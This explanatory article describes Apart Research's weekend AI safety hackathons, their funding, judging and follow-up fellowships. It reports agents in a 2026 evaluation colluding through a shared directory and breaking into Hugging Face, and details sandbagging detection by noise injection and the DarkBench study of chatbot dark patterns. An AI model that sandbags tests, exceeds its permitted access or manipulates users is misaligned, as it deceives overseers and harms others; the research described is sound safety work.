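# Many small projects or a few deep ones: Apart Research and the hackathon model of AI safety research

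## How Apart's research sprints work

Apart Research is an AI safety nonprofit best known for weekend research hackathons that anyone can join. It has run them since late 2022 and helps a small share of the teams continue their projects. AI safety is a young field with limited money and few experienced mentors, so Apart's work raises the question of whether the field should start many weekend projects or back a few long ones.

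AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend, and how to prevent it. A hackathon is a short event, common in the software industry, at which small teams build something against a deadline. Apart Research calls its hackathons research sprints. Each team writes a report, usually on a pilot, which is a small first experiment to show whether a question deserves more work. Apart uses the sprints both to try out original research and to find out which participants have a talent for it.

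### From Alignment Jams to a public appeal

The first hackathons were called Alignment Jams, after "alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They were small. One early event had 29 sign-ups and 15 participants, and the organisers connected its only physical site to remote participants by sharing a screen in an online meeting space. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons. The format soon spread to more places. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons*, an invitation to two early events, offered 12 in-person locations for a non-technical weekend on AI governance. People of all skill levels could join, in teams of one to five.

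In 2023 Apart added a Fellowship, first called Apart Lab, in which selected teams write a paper over several months. Fellows worked remotely, and Apart gave them deadlines and internal peer review. The Studio followed in late 2024 as a shorter stage between the sprint and the Fellowship. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, now Apart's chief executive, gives efficiency as the reason for adding the Studio.

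Apart ran short of money in mid-2025. It depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its general running costs. The Long-Term Future Fund, itself short of money, turned down a grant Apart had confidently expected, and Open Philanthropy gave less than Apart had hoped. Apart's leaders also conceded that they had been wrong to let the organisation grow in line with its funding from 2022 to 2024, and in 2025 the funding stopped keeping pace. Apart's leaders appealed to the public for donations.

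In explaining its shortfall, Apart wrote that foundations readily funded specific research projects and that organisations with a single technical agenda raised money more easily. It said it had struggled to find support for the general work of bringing new people into the field. Apart had just lost a grant when it wrote this, and the funders may have had other reasons.

Around the same time, chief executive Esben Kran became chairman of the board, staying on as interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. Kran was also building Seldon, which Apart Research described to its donors as a for-profit sister organisation. JaimeRV reported that by November 2025 Apart was operating at capacity with about four full-time staff. Raldúa Veuthey has since taken over as chief executive, and Kran remains on the board.

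### A team's weekend

Each sprint has a topic, which Apart usually sets with a partner organisation and divides into tracks. A typical example is Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), planned for 11 to 13 December 2026. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, such as running code or using websites. When an agent is involved in a security incident, responders need to know whether a human is steering it. The three tracks are collecting traces of real agent activity, simulating agents with a degree of human control set by the team, and developing a method for telling autonomous agents from steered ones.

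Joining is free, and the sign-up form accepts "no prior experience" as an answer. The early Jams came with introductory code, templates and data sources. For the December sprint, Apart suggests several approaches but leaves the choice to each team. One approach uses timing, since an autonomous agent tends to act at scheduled intervals, while an agent under human direction acts after receiving a message, with a delay about as long as a person would take.

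People who arrive alone can find partners at a matching session. After light introductions, they discuss specific research ideas so that teams can form around a shared question. Teams then work for about 48 hours. By the end of Sunday, each team uploads a summary and a PDF report, and it can add code, slides or a recorded presentation. The December event has $8,000 in cash prizes, and the organisers will invite selected teams to continue in the Fellowship.

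Kran has given other organisers reasons for keeping to a weekend. In Kran's experience, one day is never enough to create an original project, while a longer event puts off people who are free only at the weekend, because they expect rivals with spare weekdays to win the grand prize. Kran also found that people who have three weeks spend much less time on a project than people who have two days, although prizes can change this. These observations don't come from a controlled comparison, and they concern attendance and hours worked, which are at best loosely tied to the quality of the research.

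### How judges score the reports

Judges from outside the team read the reports, and Apart recruits many of the judges from AI safety organisations. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight of the 234 entries to the AI Incident Response Sprint, which Apart ran with the French AI safety centre CeSIA in September 2026. The sprint drew 971 sign-ups.

A judge gives each project three separate scores from one to five. The score for impact and innovation reflects how much the work would matter if it succeeded. Execution covers how soundly the team did the work, and presentation covers how clearly the team wrote it up. A public rubric defines what each number means. A 3 is "solid hackathon work", which a competent team can do in a weekend. To earn a 3 for execution, a team must also acknowledge the limits of its work. Apart expects at most 5% to 10% of projects to earn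 a 5 in any one category. The judge also writes a critique, which the team receives without the judge's name.

Apart told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including the written feedback. At that pace, reviewing all 234 entries once takes 78 to 117 hours. Judges have time to follow an argument and spot an obvious flaw, but hardly any to rerun the code or check the data.

Schipper scored five of the eight reports below 3 for execution and gave none of them a 5 on any criterion. Schipper thought two of the eight held up properly and considered that normal for a weekend event with no entry requirements.

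The scores also rose as the evening went on. Before submitting them, Schipper compared the first four reports with the last four and found that the average had risen by 0.75 of a level for presentation, 0.5 for impact and 0.25 for execution. With only four reports in each half, the later ones may simply have been better, so Schipper reread the first four and found that two of the judgements held and two had been too harsh. A report's place in the pile can therefore affect its score, and few judges are likely to check for this. Unless several judges score the same report, a fraction of a level could decide whether a report near the cut-off gets a prize or an invitation.

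### After the weekend

In November 2025, JaimeRV described a three-stage path that began with a 48-hour sprint. In the Studio, selected participants spent four to six weeks turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal. The Fellowship then gave them four to six months to turn the proposal into a paper. At each stage, Apart chose whom to keep based on what they had produced rather than their earlier credentials.

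Most teams stop after the weekend, and Apart intends this. "Off-boarding after a Sprint or Studio is a feature", JaimeRV wrote. Those who leave keep their report and the experience of writing it, and the staff can spend their time on the projects that look most promising. Apart's leaders said during the 2025 appeal that most of the organisation's working hours went to the later stages rather than the hackathons. Apart therefore focuses more on depth than the number of sprints suggests, since it starts many projects with little staff time and puts most of its labour into a few.

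Apart no longer lists the Studio among its programmes. Its autumn 2026 description of itself, *Accelerating AI safety through research, evaluations, and field-building*, names only Sprints and Fellowships, and recent sprints send their best teams straight to the Fellowship. Apart advertises a Fellowship of 12 to 24 weeks, with a research project manager to support each team, and tells applicants that they get in by winning a sprint. It also runs Partnered Fellowships for people who want to join a research project rather than bring one from a hackathon.

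### Sprints in 2026

The year began with a hackathon on manipulation by AI, held from 9 to 11 January. More than 500 people took part and submitted 70 projects. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* that the top teams were invited to show posters at a workshop on AI manipulation in Paris in February. Apart had planned the hackathon with the workshop's organisers. The posters gave weekend work an audience of specialists within seven weeks, but acceptance at a venue with no link to the event would be stronger evidence of quality.

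Apart planned to repeat the arrangement in April with a hackathon on AI and biosecurity, organised with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. The organisers expected more than 100 teams and recruited over 40 judges. One track covered screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but this can miss a variant that an AI system has designed to work like a known pathogen with a different sequence. The other tracks covered early warning of pandemics, software tools for defensive biosecurity work, and the security of benchtop machines that can now print sequences as long as the genome of a small RNA virus.

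Open participation is riskier here than in most fields because the same result may help an attacker as much as a defender. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that the organisers dropped proposed tracks that would have tested biosafety measures by trying to defeat them. The organisers also planned to review every submission for dangerous information before publishing it, to hold back code and data that would make misuse easier, and to teach participants about responsible disclosure. Reviewing submissions helps prevent dangerous findings from spreading but cannot stop a team from making them, so much depends on which questions the organisers allow.

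The autumn events were all about AI agents, and most of them stemmed from one incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared directory and used it as a message board, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apart and CeSIA based their September sprint on this break-in. A sprint on collusion followed in October, online and in New York. According to allai.events' *AI Collusion Research Sprint*, participants were to run controlled experiments on when agents collude and how an auditor can tell coordination from coincidence.

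Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), set for 6 to 8 November, asked how large groups of agents organise themselves and how people can contain and oversee them. It pointed teams to data that had not existed a few months earlier, including a reconstruction of the code the agents had used in the attack. Three-day events suit this kind of work because the questions are new, the data are public, and a small team can try something without waiting for a grant.

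### Apart's present shape

Sprints are now only one part of what Apart does, though outsiders know it mainly for its hackathons. Its Research Division studies harmful manipulation by advanced AI. It builds benchmarks and other evaluation methods, tests models with them and publishes the findings. In autumn 2026 Apart listed a team of eight. Four were research scientists or evaluation engineers working on Apart's own research agenda, one coordinated the sprints and another led the Fellowship.

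In late October 2026, Apart's website listed only two programmes, Sprints and Fellowships. By early December, Apart had added Grand Challenges, which it describes as "Research programs on hard open problems in AI safety." Critics of the hackathon model consider such problems out of reach for short projects.

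## The reasoning for breadth and for depth

Apart's argument for starting many small projects has five premises, which appear in different places in its funding applications and public statements:

- Nobody knows in advance which research directions will pay off.
- A weekend pilot gives useful information about whether a direction deserves more work.
- Judges can pick out the promising pilots.
- Enough support exists to develop the pilots they pick.
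- What people produce at a sprint shows their talent better than a CV does.

The hackathon model's value as a way of finding research directions depends on every claim on this list except the one about talent. That claim could be true even if the others are false, since a team may show great skill on a question that turns out not to be worth pursuing.

### Why Apart favours many pilots

In a funding application from late 2024, Apart Research wrote that it wanted to "enable broad exploration of empirical research" and described its output as "a multitude of AI safety pilot experiments". Kran has said that Apart looks for under-explored agendas, and that moving towards topics that already have attention and open calls for proposals would make it easier to raise money but would defeat Apart's purpose. Kran's examples of neglected topics include the psychology of language models, which Apart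 took up in 2022, and dark patterns (designs that manipulate users).

Kran also pointed to the biochemist Katalin Karikó. Funders repeatedly rejected her work on messenger RNA before it led to Covid vaccines. Her career shows that funders can miss a great idea, but one case can't show how often rejected ideas are good.

Apart has explored a narrower range of research than its stated aim suggests. Kran acknowledges that most of its early papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, because that was the former research director's focus. Apart and its partners also choose the topic of each sprint, so the teams explore many approaches to a subject that the organisers consider important.

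Low cost is a large part of the appeal of hackathons. In the 2024 application, Apart put the direct cost of a published paper at $7,266, after allowing for teams that never publish. It put the cost of running a hackathon, which produces a whole weekend of pilot projects, at a similar $2,000 to $12,000.

How much a pilot reveals depends on the research question. Apart contrasts its sprints, where teams run experiments during the weekend, with academic workshops, where people present experiments they ran beforehand. The sprint format suits new topics and tasks that need many contributions. In March 2024, Apart held a hackathon with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and wanted new tests for them. The 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tests, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working implementations. Each test was useful to METR by itself, so the event could succeed without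 anyone finding a new research direction.

Pilots meant to open up a new direction are harder to interpret. Kran has observed that teams often have no working code on Sunday morning and still win the top prize that night, so their main result may rest on less than a day's work. A positive result can justify another month of work, but a negative one is ambiguous because the idea may be wrong or the team may have run out of time.

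Apart wrote in 2024 that it invited fellows based on the judges' reviews, "disregarding CVs", which helps people whom a recruiter would pass over. According to Apart Research, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics joined METR's technical staff largely because of the 2024 hackathon. But the method also "selects for teams that are able to iterate fast", according to the 2024 application. Speed is useful in research, but a weekend gives judges little chance to see whether someone can stay with a hard problem for a year.

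### What selection does to breadth

As an invented example, suppose sprints produce 200 pilots and each has a 2% chance of being worth developing. The expected number of good projects is 200 × 0.02 = 4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Breadth would be an excellent strategy if finding good ideas were the whole task.

Now suppose judges advance 60% of the good projects and 10% of the rest. On average, 2.4 of the four good projects pass, along with 19.6 of the other 196. About one in nine of these 22 teams has a good project. If Apart has ten follow-up places and no further way to distinguish between the teams, it develops about one good project and loses the other three.

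| Invented scenario | Teams that pass | Good projects among them | Follow-up places | Good projects developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pilots | 22.0 | 2.4 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 400 pilots, same bar | 44.0 | 4.8 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 200 pilots, half the false positives | 12.2 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 200 pilots, twice the places | 22.0 | 2.4 | 20 | 2.2 |

Doubling the number of pilots doesn't change how many good projects are selected, because twice as many good and bad projects compete for the same ten places. Halving the judges' false positives nearly doubles that number. Selection and follow-up therefore limit the benefit of running more pilots.

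The example assumes that Apart fills its places at random from the teams that pass, which understates the benefit of breadth. Judges could instead score every project on a fine scale and give the places to the ten highest scorers. If the scores of good and ordinary projects form two overlapping bell curves, with the same pass rates as before, Apart would develop about 1.7 good projects from 200 pilots and 2.4 from 400. Doubling the number of pilots would therefore raise the yield by only about 40%. That gain also depends on judges being able to rank the best entries against one another, which is harder than separating competent work from poor work.

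A second filter after the weekend can make up for some weak judging. According to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*, teams invited to apply for the Studio had about two weeks to turn their project into a polished blog post or similar product. This gave Apart a better sample of each team's ability, screened out people who didn't want to continue, and took little staff time. It may also have screened out good researchers with demanding jobs. Now that Apart no longer lists the Studio, more depends on the weekend scores and on conversations afterwards. For its December 2026 sprint, Apart plans to invite the top teams to interviews or discussions about a fellowship.

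Real success rates may be higher than the hypothetical 2%. Apart Research told funders that one early sprint, on failures in systems of several AI agents, led to 21 projects and two workshop papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, or almost one paper for every ten projects. But Apart picked this sprint to show what its events could achieve, and a project can produce a respectable workshop paper without opening a research direction worth pursuing.

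### Can judges pick out the good ones?

Schipper's account of the September 2026 incident response sprint is useful because Schipper expected to judge inconsistently and took precautions. A judge who has at most half an hour for each report has to rely heavily on first impressions, and an attractive layout can make the method seem sounder than it is.

Before opening a report, Schipper copied out Apart's rubric word for word, believing that anyone who paraphrases a rubric ends up scoring against a different one. Schipper then asked the same questions about each report, such as whether an outsider could check its central claim, and let each answer affect only one of the three scores. Schipper also wrote a sentence explaining each project's score, so that later reports could be compared with the sentence instead of a memory. Finally, a short script that could not change any score compared the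 two halves of the pile.

Schipper's standard drifted anyway, and Schipper noticed only because of the script. Most judges presumably have nothing like it, and judges also differ from one another. A report that a strict judge read early could easily lose to a weaker one that a lenient judge read late in the evening.

This is one judge's experience with eight reports, so it can't establish the sprint's error rate, whether two judges would agree about the same report, or whether high scores predict good research later. Apart could easily check agreement by sending a sample of reports to two judges. It would be harder to check whether scores predict later research, because teams with low scores rarely get the support they would need to show what they could do.

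Georgia Tech's AI safety student group ran a track on testing AI models within a general AI hackathon of about 350 people, with Apart among its supporters. Six of the 16 teams that entered the track produced solid and relevant work, according to Yixiong, the group's co-director. Yixiong called the rest "very noisy" and explained that teams could submit the same project to as many tracks as they liked. One of the six projects measured how often a model still refused harmful requests after the team altered the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. Most of the solid work came from people new to AI safety, which supports Apart's claim that open events uncover talent.

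The rate of six solid entries in 16 is weak evidence of how many projects deserve months of further work, since "solid" was the organisers' own verdict and partly meant that an entry was on topic. The entry rules also matter, because some of the noise came from letting teams enter many tracks, which an organiser can stop without improving the judging. Yixiong also thought that a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid entries.

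### The case for depth

Even with better judging, a programme that chooses among weekend reports will favour work that is quick and easy to understand, because judges can choose only among the projects that teams submit, and some questions produce nothing to show after a weekend. A team that spends two days learning why a problem is hard has little to upload on Sunday, while a team with an easier question has a graph and a working demonstration.

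Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher, makes this argument about alignment research as a whole in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which does not discuss Apart. Wentworth calls the pattern "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth illustrates it with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets modest but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress,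 but they can hardly measure whether his work matters. When this happens across a field, the field fills with people working on tractable problems, whether or not those problems are important.

Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation for why newcomers choose easier problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she goes back to something easier and later finds a reason why it is useful. Wentworth thinks that the people who can make progress on such problems usually have about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, and that only years of study can provide it. If that is right, newcomers won't make progress on the hardest problems through weekend projects, however many they do.

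The post assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong things, and much of its argument depends on this claim. Wentworth links to arguments for it elsewhere. One later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. The same reviewer cited Leo Gao's comment on the post that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. This is close to Apart's reasoning, since a field where a few projects produce most of the value has a reason to try many. Another reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but thought that researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

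The selection argument applies to sprints even if Wentworth is wrong about the field. In the invented example, the 2% of pilots that are good are those a judge could in principle recognise after a weekend, which would exclude Alice's problem. Apart can partly correct for this by rewarding teams that explain clearly why an approach failed, and by supporting some long projects that did not start as pilots.

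A different answer is to begin with short projects and work up to long ones. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises newcomers to spend no more than a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in stretches of one to two weeks and decide at the end of each whether to continue, dropping the project by default unless it looks truly promising.

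Nanda reasons that people learn fastest when feedback is quick. Running an experiment and reading the result takes minutes or hours, so a beginner can practise it many times in a week. Learning to choose good problems takes far longer, because a researcher may wait months to find out whether a choice was good. Nanda also thinks people learn more about whether they would enjoy the work from a weekend project than from a long spell of reading.

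Nanda's advice is good support for using sprints as training and for ending most small projects early. It is weaker support for using sprints to find new directions. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about novelty or the quality of their ideas in the mini-projects, and warns that novices often become confident in a direction before they can recognise a bad one. The advice is also for a field that Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone, with short feedback loops and modest computing needs. Nanda expects one person to do many projects in a row and review each for at least an hour afterwards. A typical sprint participant does one, so only those who continue get the learning Nanda describes.

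### Fewer people, chosen first

Other organisers have tried to solve the selection problem before the event. In *Hacking away at p(doom)*, Prince and Muthu describe an AI security hackathon they ran in London in 2025 for potential founders. More than 160 people registered, and the organisers held calls with the most promising before admitting about 30. A dozen teams then worked for 12 hours. Prince and Muthu argue that a hand-picked group attracts better people, costs less to organise, and lets judges assess each project more accurately because there are fewer projects. They also told teams to show only live code, so that polished presentations would count for less.

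They saw diminishing returns beyond about 12 hours, whereas Kran found that one day was never enough for an original project. The two views are compatible because the events had different aims. A team can build a product prototype in 12 hours, but a research pilot also needs a result and some reason to believe it.

In the invented example, Apart would have 12 vetted teams and ten follow-up places, so it could support almost every team and would hardly need judges. To develop the same 1.1 good projects as it would from the open event with 200 pilots, Apart would need about 11% of the vetted teams to have a good project, instead of 2%. Careful vetting might achieve that large improvement. But it puts people who look unimpressive on paper at a disadvantage, because the London organisers asked applicants for a LinkedIn profile and a personal website or GitHub page. Apart set out to find the people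 such a filter can miss.

Apart Research acknowledged a possible limit to breadth in its 2025 appeal for funds, listing among its risks that "we could face diminishing returns on novelty for our research hackathon model". Apart planned to respond by staying in close contact with AI labs and safety organisations and moving quickly to neglected topics.

The 98% chance of at least one good project in the invented example assumes that the 200 pilots succeed or fail independently. If they instead amount to 20 distinct ideas, each tried by ten teams that all succeed or all fail, the expected number of good projects is still four, but the chance of finding any falls to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Two hundred teams with the same topic and the same suggested approaches could easily be closer to this case than to 200 independent attempts. Changing the topic between sprints and letting teams choose their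 own questions both help reduce this repetition.

AI agents can now produce almost any number of pilot projects, which makes selection matter even more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, AI models can complete. In METR's original results that length doubled every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Commercial AI hackathons in China suggest how selection can go wrong. A student who has organised and entered several told 差评, for its report *PPT拿奖、大厂蹭量、投资人白嫖* (2026), that AI-assisted entries are often little more than an attractive front end, and that prizes can depend on looks and a lively pitch. Research sprints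 may fare better, since some of those events allow only an afternoon for the work. The organisers of LakeCTF, a security contest at the Swiss university EPFL, write in *The no-LLM policy* that the best strategy in competitive hacking is now to tune one's AI agents instead of learning the subject. Agents are much weaker at deciding what to investigate. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A working prototype is therefore weaker evidence of talent than it was when Apart began, and judges can learn more from why a team chose its question and how it tested the answer.

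## Weekend projects that became papers

Several sprint projects have become papers at machine-learning conferences after six months to nearly two years of further work. One of the best documented began in June 2024, at a sprint on detecting deception that Apart ran with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

### Adding noise to a model that fails on purpose

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities. Deliberately doing badly on such a test is called sandbagging, and it can make a model look safer than it is. At the June sprint, a team of five that included Cameron Tice, a recent biology graduate, tried to catch sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour.

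The method relies on sandbagging being harder than answering honestly. To fail a multiple-choice test on purpose, a model has to work out the right answer and then avoid it. Noise damages both abilities. If the ability to avoid the answer is more fragile, then within a certain range of noise the model can still find the right answer but can no longer avoid giving it, so its score rises. A model that was already doing its best isn't avoiding right answers, so noise usually just lowers its score.

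Noise can raise a model's score without uncovering hidden knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that avoids every right answer scores 0%, and enough noise to make it guess at random would raise its score to about 25%. That rise would still be suspicious, but only a score clearly above 25% shows that the model knew some of the answers.

By Sunday the team had results for two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 small, which it had instructed to underperform. As the team added noise, both models improved just before the level at which a normal model loses its ability. The sprint had 189 participants and 21 final entries, and the organisers named this project among the top eight.

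*An update on Sandbagging Detection through Model Degradation* later reported that the method also worked on models fine-tuned (further trained) to underperform. The main alternative is to train a suspect model on the test until its real ability appears. Training by reward fails if the model never produces the right behaviour, and training on examples requires someone to write them. Adding noise avoids both problems and needs far less computing. But it did not restore a model's full performance, so the team developed it as a warning sign. One commenter pointed out that a developer could train a model to withstand noise, which might defeat the method.

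Specialists joined the project after the weekend. By the end of 2024 it had eight authors, including Teun van der Weij, who had already studied how models can imitate weaker ones. Tice, Kreer and colleagues presented *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment* at a NeurIPS workshop. By then they had tested a range of model sizes on three sets of multiple-choice questions and built a classifier to flag sandbagging. The main NeurIPS conference accepted the full paper, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025), about a year and a half after the sprint. It lists ten authors, twice as many as the original team.

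Others have since tried the method. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a course project, reproduced the main effect on a small Qwen model answering school mathematics questions, but only for some random draws of noise. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* called noise "surprisingly ineffective" in one training experiment, though its author suspected better algorithms could do much more.

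The hardest test came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify them. The sandbagging models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could check what each could really do. After the contest, the researchers tried an adapted form of noise injection and measured its effect with an improvement ratio:

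improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably. The ratio also uses the best of several noisy results, so luck pushes it above 1. The researchers had typically seen accuracy double in models that had only been told to sandbag. The team at the sprint had therefore tested its idea on an easy case, which is reasonable for a pilot but provides little evidence about a model that has learned to hide its abilities.

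Taylor and colleagues had more success with training. A single correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability of every sandbagging model, although the same training sometimes improved honest models too. Their noise results came from only two sandbagging models, both built on the same version of Llama, and the researchers knew which models were sandbagging when they ran the test.

Writing for Apart in November 2025, JaimeRV said that Anthropic and the UK institute had "used" the method, without saying how. The institute tested it, with discouraging results. One of the institute paper's 13 authors works at Anthropic, but this doesn't show that the company uses noise injection in its own evaluations. "Used" suggests that both organisations rely on the method, so "tested by the UK institute" would be a fairer description.

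*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists the method among five proposed ways to detect sandbagging and notes that it requires access to a model's weights. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model could not use it.

### From neurons to addition

Three earlier projects were in mechanistic interpretability, the main subject of Apart's first papers. The weekend's work gave one paper a method and another a first example, while in the last case it mainly gave the participants a way into the field.

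Data scientist Alex Foote's weekend project studied neurons, the small units inside a model that activate in response to particular patterns in text. Researchers often study a neuron by collecting passages that activate it strongly, but a long passage doesn't show which words matter. Foote cut such passages down to the words needed to activate the neuron, then swapped words to see which alternatives also activated it. The follow-up paper, *Neuron to Graph*, combined the results into a diagram of the patterns that activate a neuron, which a program could compare with the neuron's behaviour on new text. This made the method practical on a large scale, and Foote and the co-authors used a single graphics card to produce diagrams for every neuron in a six-layer model.

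*Neuron to Graph* reached ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, within about six months of the first Alignment Jams. Apart Research told funders that the project had become "a publication at ICLR 2023", although according to the same application, Apart's ICLR work that year was in a workshop track. Interpretability researchers have since shifted much of their attention from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into more meaningful parts, so the paper is now mainly of historical interest.

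Joseph Miller and Clement Neo used an early sprint to look for a single neuron with an obvious function. They found one in GPT-2 Large, a model OpenAI released in 2019, that made the word "an" more likely to come next. They tested this on pairs of sentences, one calling for "a" and the other for "an". Copying the neuron's activity from one sentence to the other changed the model's prediction. Their blog post presented a small but complete result, though it did not explain how the model computed that "an" was needed.

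Neo pursued that kind of question with new co-authors in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, which appeared in late 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They looked for neurons that promote a particular next word and traced which attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words, activated them. Some heads recognised contexts in which the word belonged. The paper came out nearly two years after the post, and Miller was not an author. The sprint gave Neo an example and an introduction to the subject, but most of the paper's method came later.

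In a testimonial published by Apart Research, Miller credited the sprints with an introduction to interpretability, a collaborator and a first research post, and said that they had "substantially accelerated / partly caused" a move into full-time research. Neo, who had started at one sprint, later co-authored the noise-injection paper, which came from another.

Philip Quirke was an IT professional with no AI experience. An unsigned testimonial in an application by Apart Research describes "a tough weekend" that brought "some (little) progress". The testimonial is almost certainly Quirke's, because Apart later published its closing line under Quirke's name. Quirke joined the Fellowship and wrote *Understanding Addition in Transformers* with Fazl Barez, then a research leader at Apart. The main ICLR conference accepted the paper in 2024.

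The paper explains how a very small model adds whole numbers. The model handles each column of digits largely separately, much as people do on paper, and uses different procedures for different columns. It does poorly when a carry has to pass through several columns. In 445 + 555, for example, the carry from the last column raises the middle column from 9 to 10, which sends a carry to the first column and raises it from 9 to 10 as well. Such sums were rare in the model's training data, and its single layer left little room to pass the carry along. A tiny model that adds is far from the systems that worry AI safety researchers, but they can check an explanation of it closely because the correct procedure for addition is known.

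Quirke later produced five papers, according to JaimeRV. Quirke had so little to show after the weekend that judges who looked only at those results could easily have missed this potential. The moderators' encouragement and the months of support that followed probably mattered more than the pilot.

### Hackathons for a client

Two of the sprints that led to papers had a partner with a specific need.

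For the March 2024 hackathon, called Code Red, METR wanted tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves or carry out research and development. The announcement, *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, asked participants to write the tests in METR's Task Standard, a common format for describing tests in code. Participants produced only about one working test for every eight ideas.

Ten participants who had built tests entered the Fellowship and began five research projects. About six months later, Apart Research reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted papers from two of the projects and that the other three were still in progress. *CryptoFormalEval* tested whether language models could find flaws in cryptographic protocols with the help of software that checks the protocols mathematically. *Rethinking CyberSecEval* criticised tests that Meta used to measure the cybersecurity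 risks of its Llama models. JaimeRV reports that the researchers presented this criticism directly to Meta's internal team. It is unclear whether Meta changed its tests as a result.

Apart calls the five "original research projects", and it is not clear that any of them extended a test built at the hackathon. Code Red is therefore better evidence that a sprint can find capable people than that a weekend pilot can become a paper. Some of the tests participants built may also have become outdated quickly. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3cb)*, which describes another set of tests for AI agents, calls METR's Task Standard "practically discontinued", so reusing good ideas from those tests in another format would mean rewriting the code.

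The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, was preparing a report on the risks of systems with many AI agents and wanted examples of how such systems could fail. Its 2023 sprint with Apart attracted more than 150 sign-ups and led to the two NeurIPS workshop papers mentioned earlier. Two submissions also contributed to the report.

Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, told Apart Research that organising the event had gone smoothly, that turnout was higher than expected and that participants enjoyed it. His published comment did not cover the quality of the submissions. The report is better evidence of their quality, because the foundation had its own reasons to leave out weak examples. Weekend projects also suit a report on possible failures, since one convincing example can be useful before anyone has studied how common the failure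 is.

### DarkBench and its origins

Apart's best-known paper, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), began at a sprint, though an Apart founder led much of the original work. It measures how often chatbots use dark patterns, and its acknowledgements thank Apart for organising the sprints "where this work originated from".

The first version came from a 2024 hackathon on multi-agent security, separate from the one for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In *Seemingly Human*, Park, Lu and Kran (2024) sampled 500 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used another AI model to look for nine kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as encouraging users to reveal private information. They also sent the same user messages to two newer versions of OpenAI's models. They noticed that the AI judge had mislabelled a few conversations.

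*Benchmarking Dark Patterns in LLMs*, by Nguyen, Kundu and Jawhar, replaced the shared conversations with questions designed to provoke dark patterns. Every model answered the same questions, which made the models easier to compare. Members of both teams worked together on the final paper, which broadened the test.

| | Park and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Kran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
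| Material | 500 shared conversations | 392 questions | 660 questions |
| Models compared | ChatGPT and two OpenAI models | 2 models from two companies | 14 models from five companies |
| Who judged the answers | One AI model | The two models being tested | Three AI models, with human experts checking samples |

Kran and colleagues found dark patterns in 48% of the 9,240 conversations. The most common, at 79%, was "sneaking", in which a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase. The least common, at 13%, was sycophancy, in which a chatbot misleads users by telling them what they want to hear. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the questions were meant to provoke bad behaviour. One of the three AI judges, Google's Gemini, also rated its own family of models more leniently for brand bias than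 the other two did.

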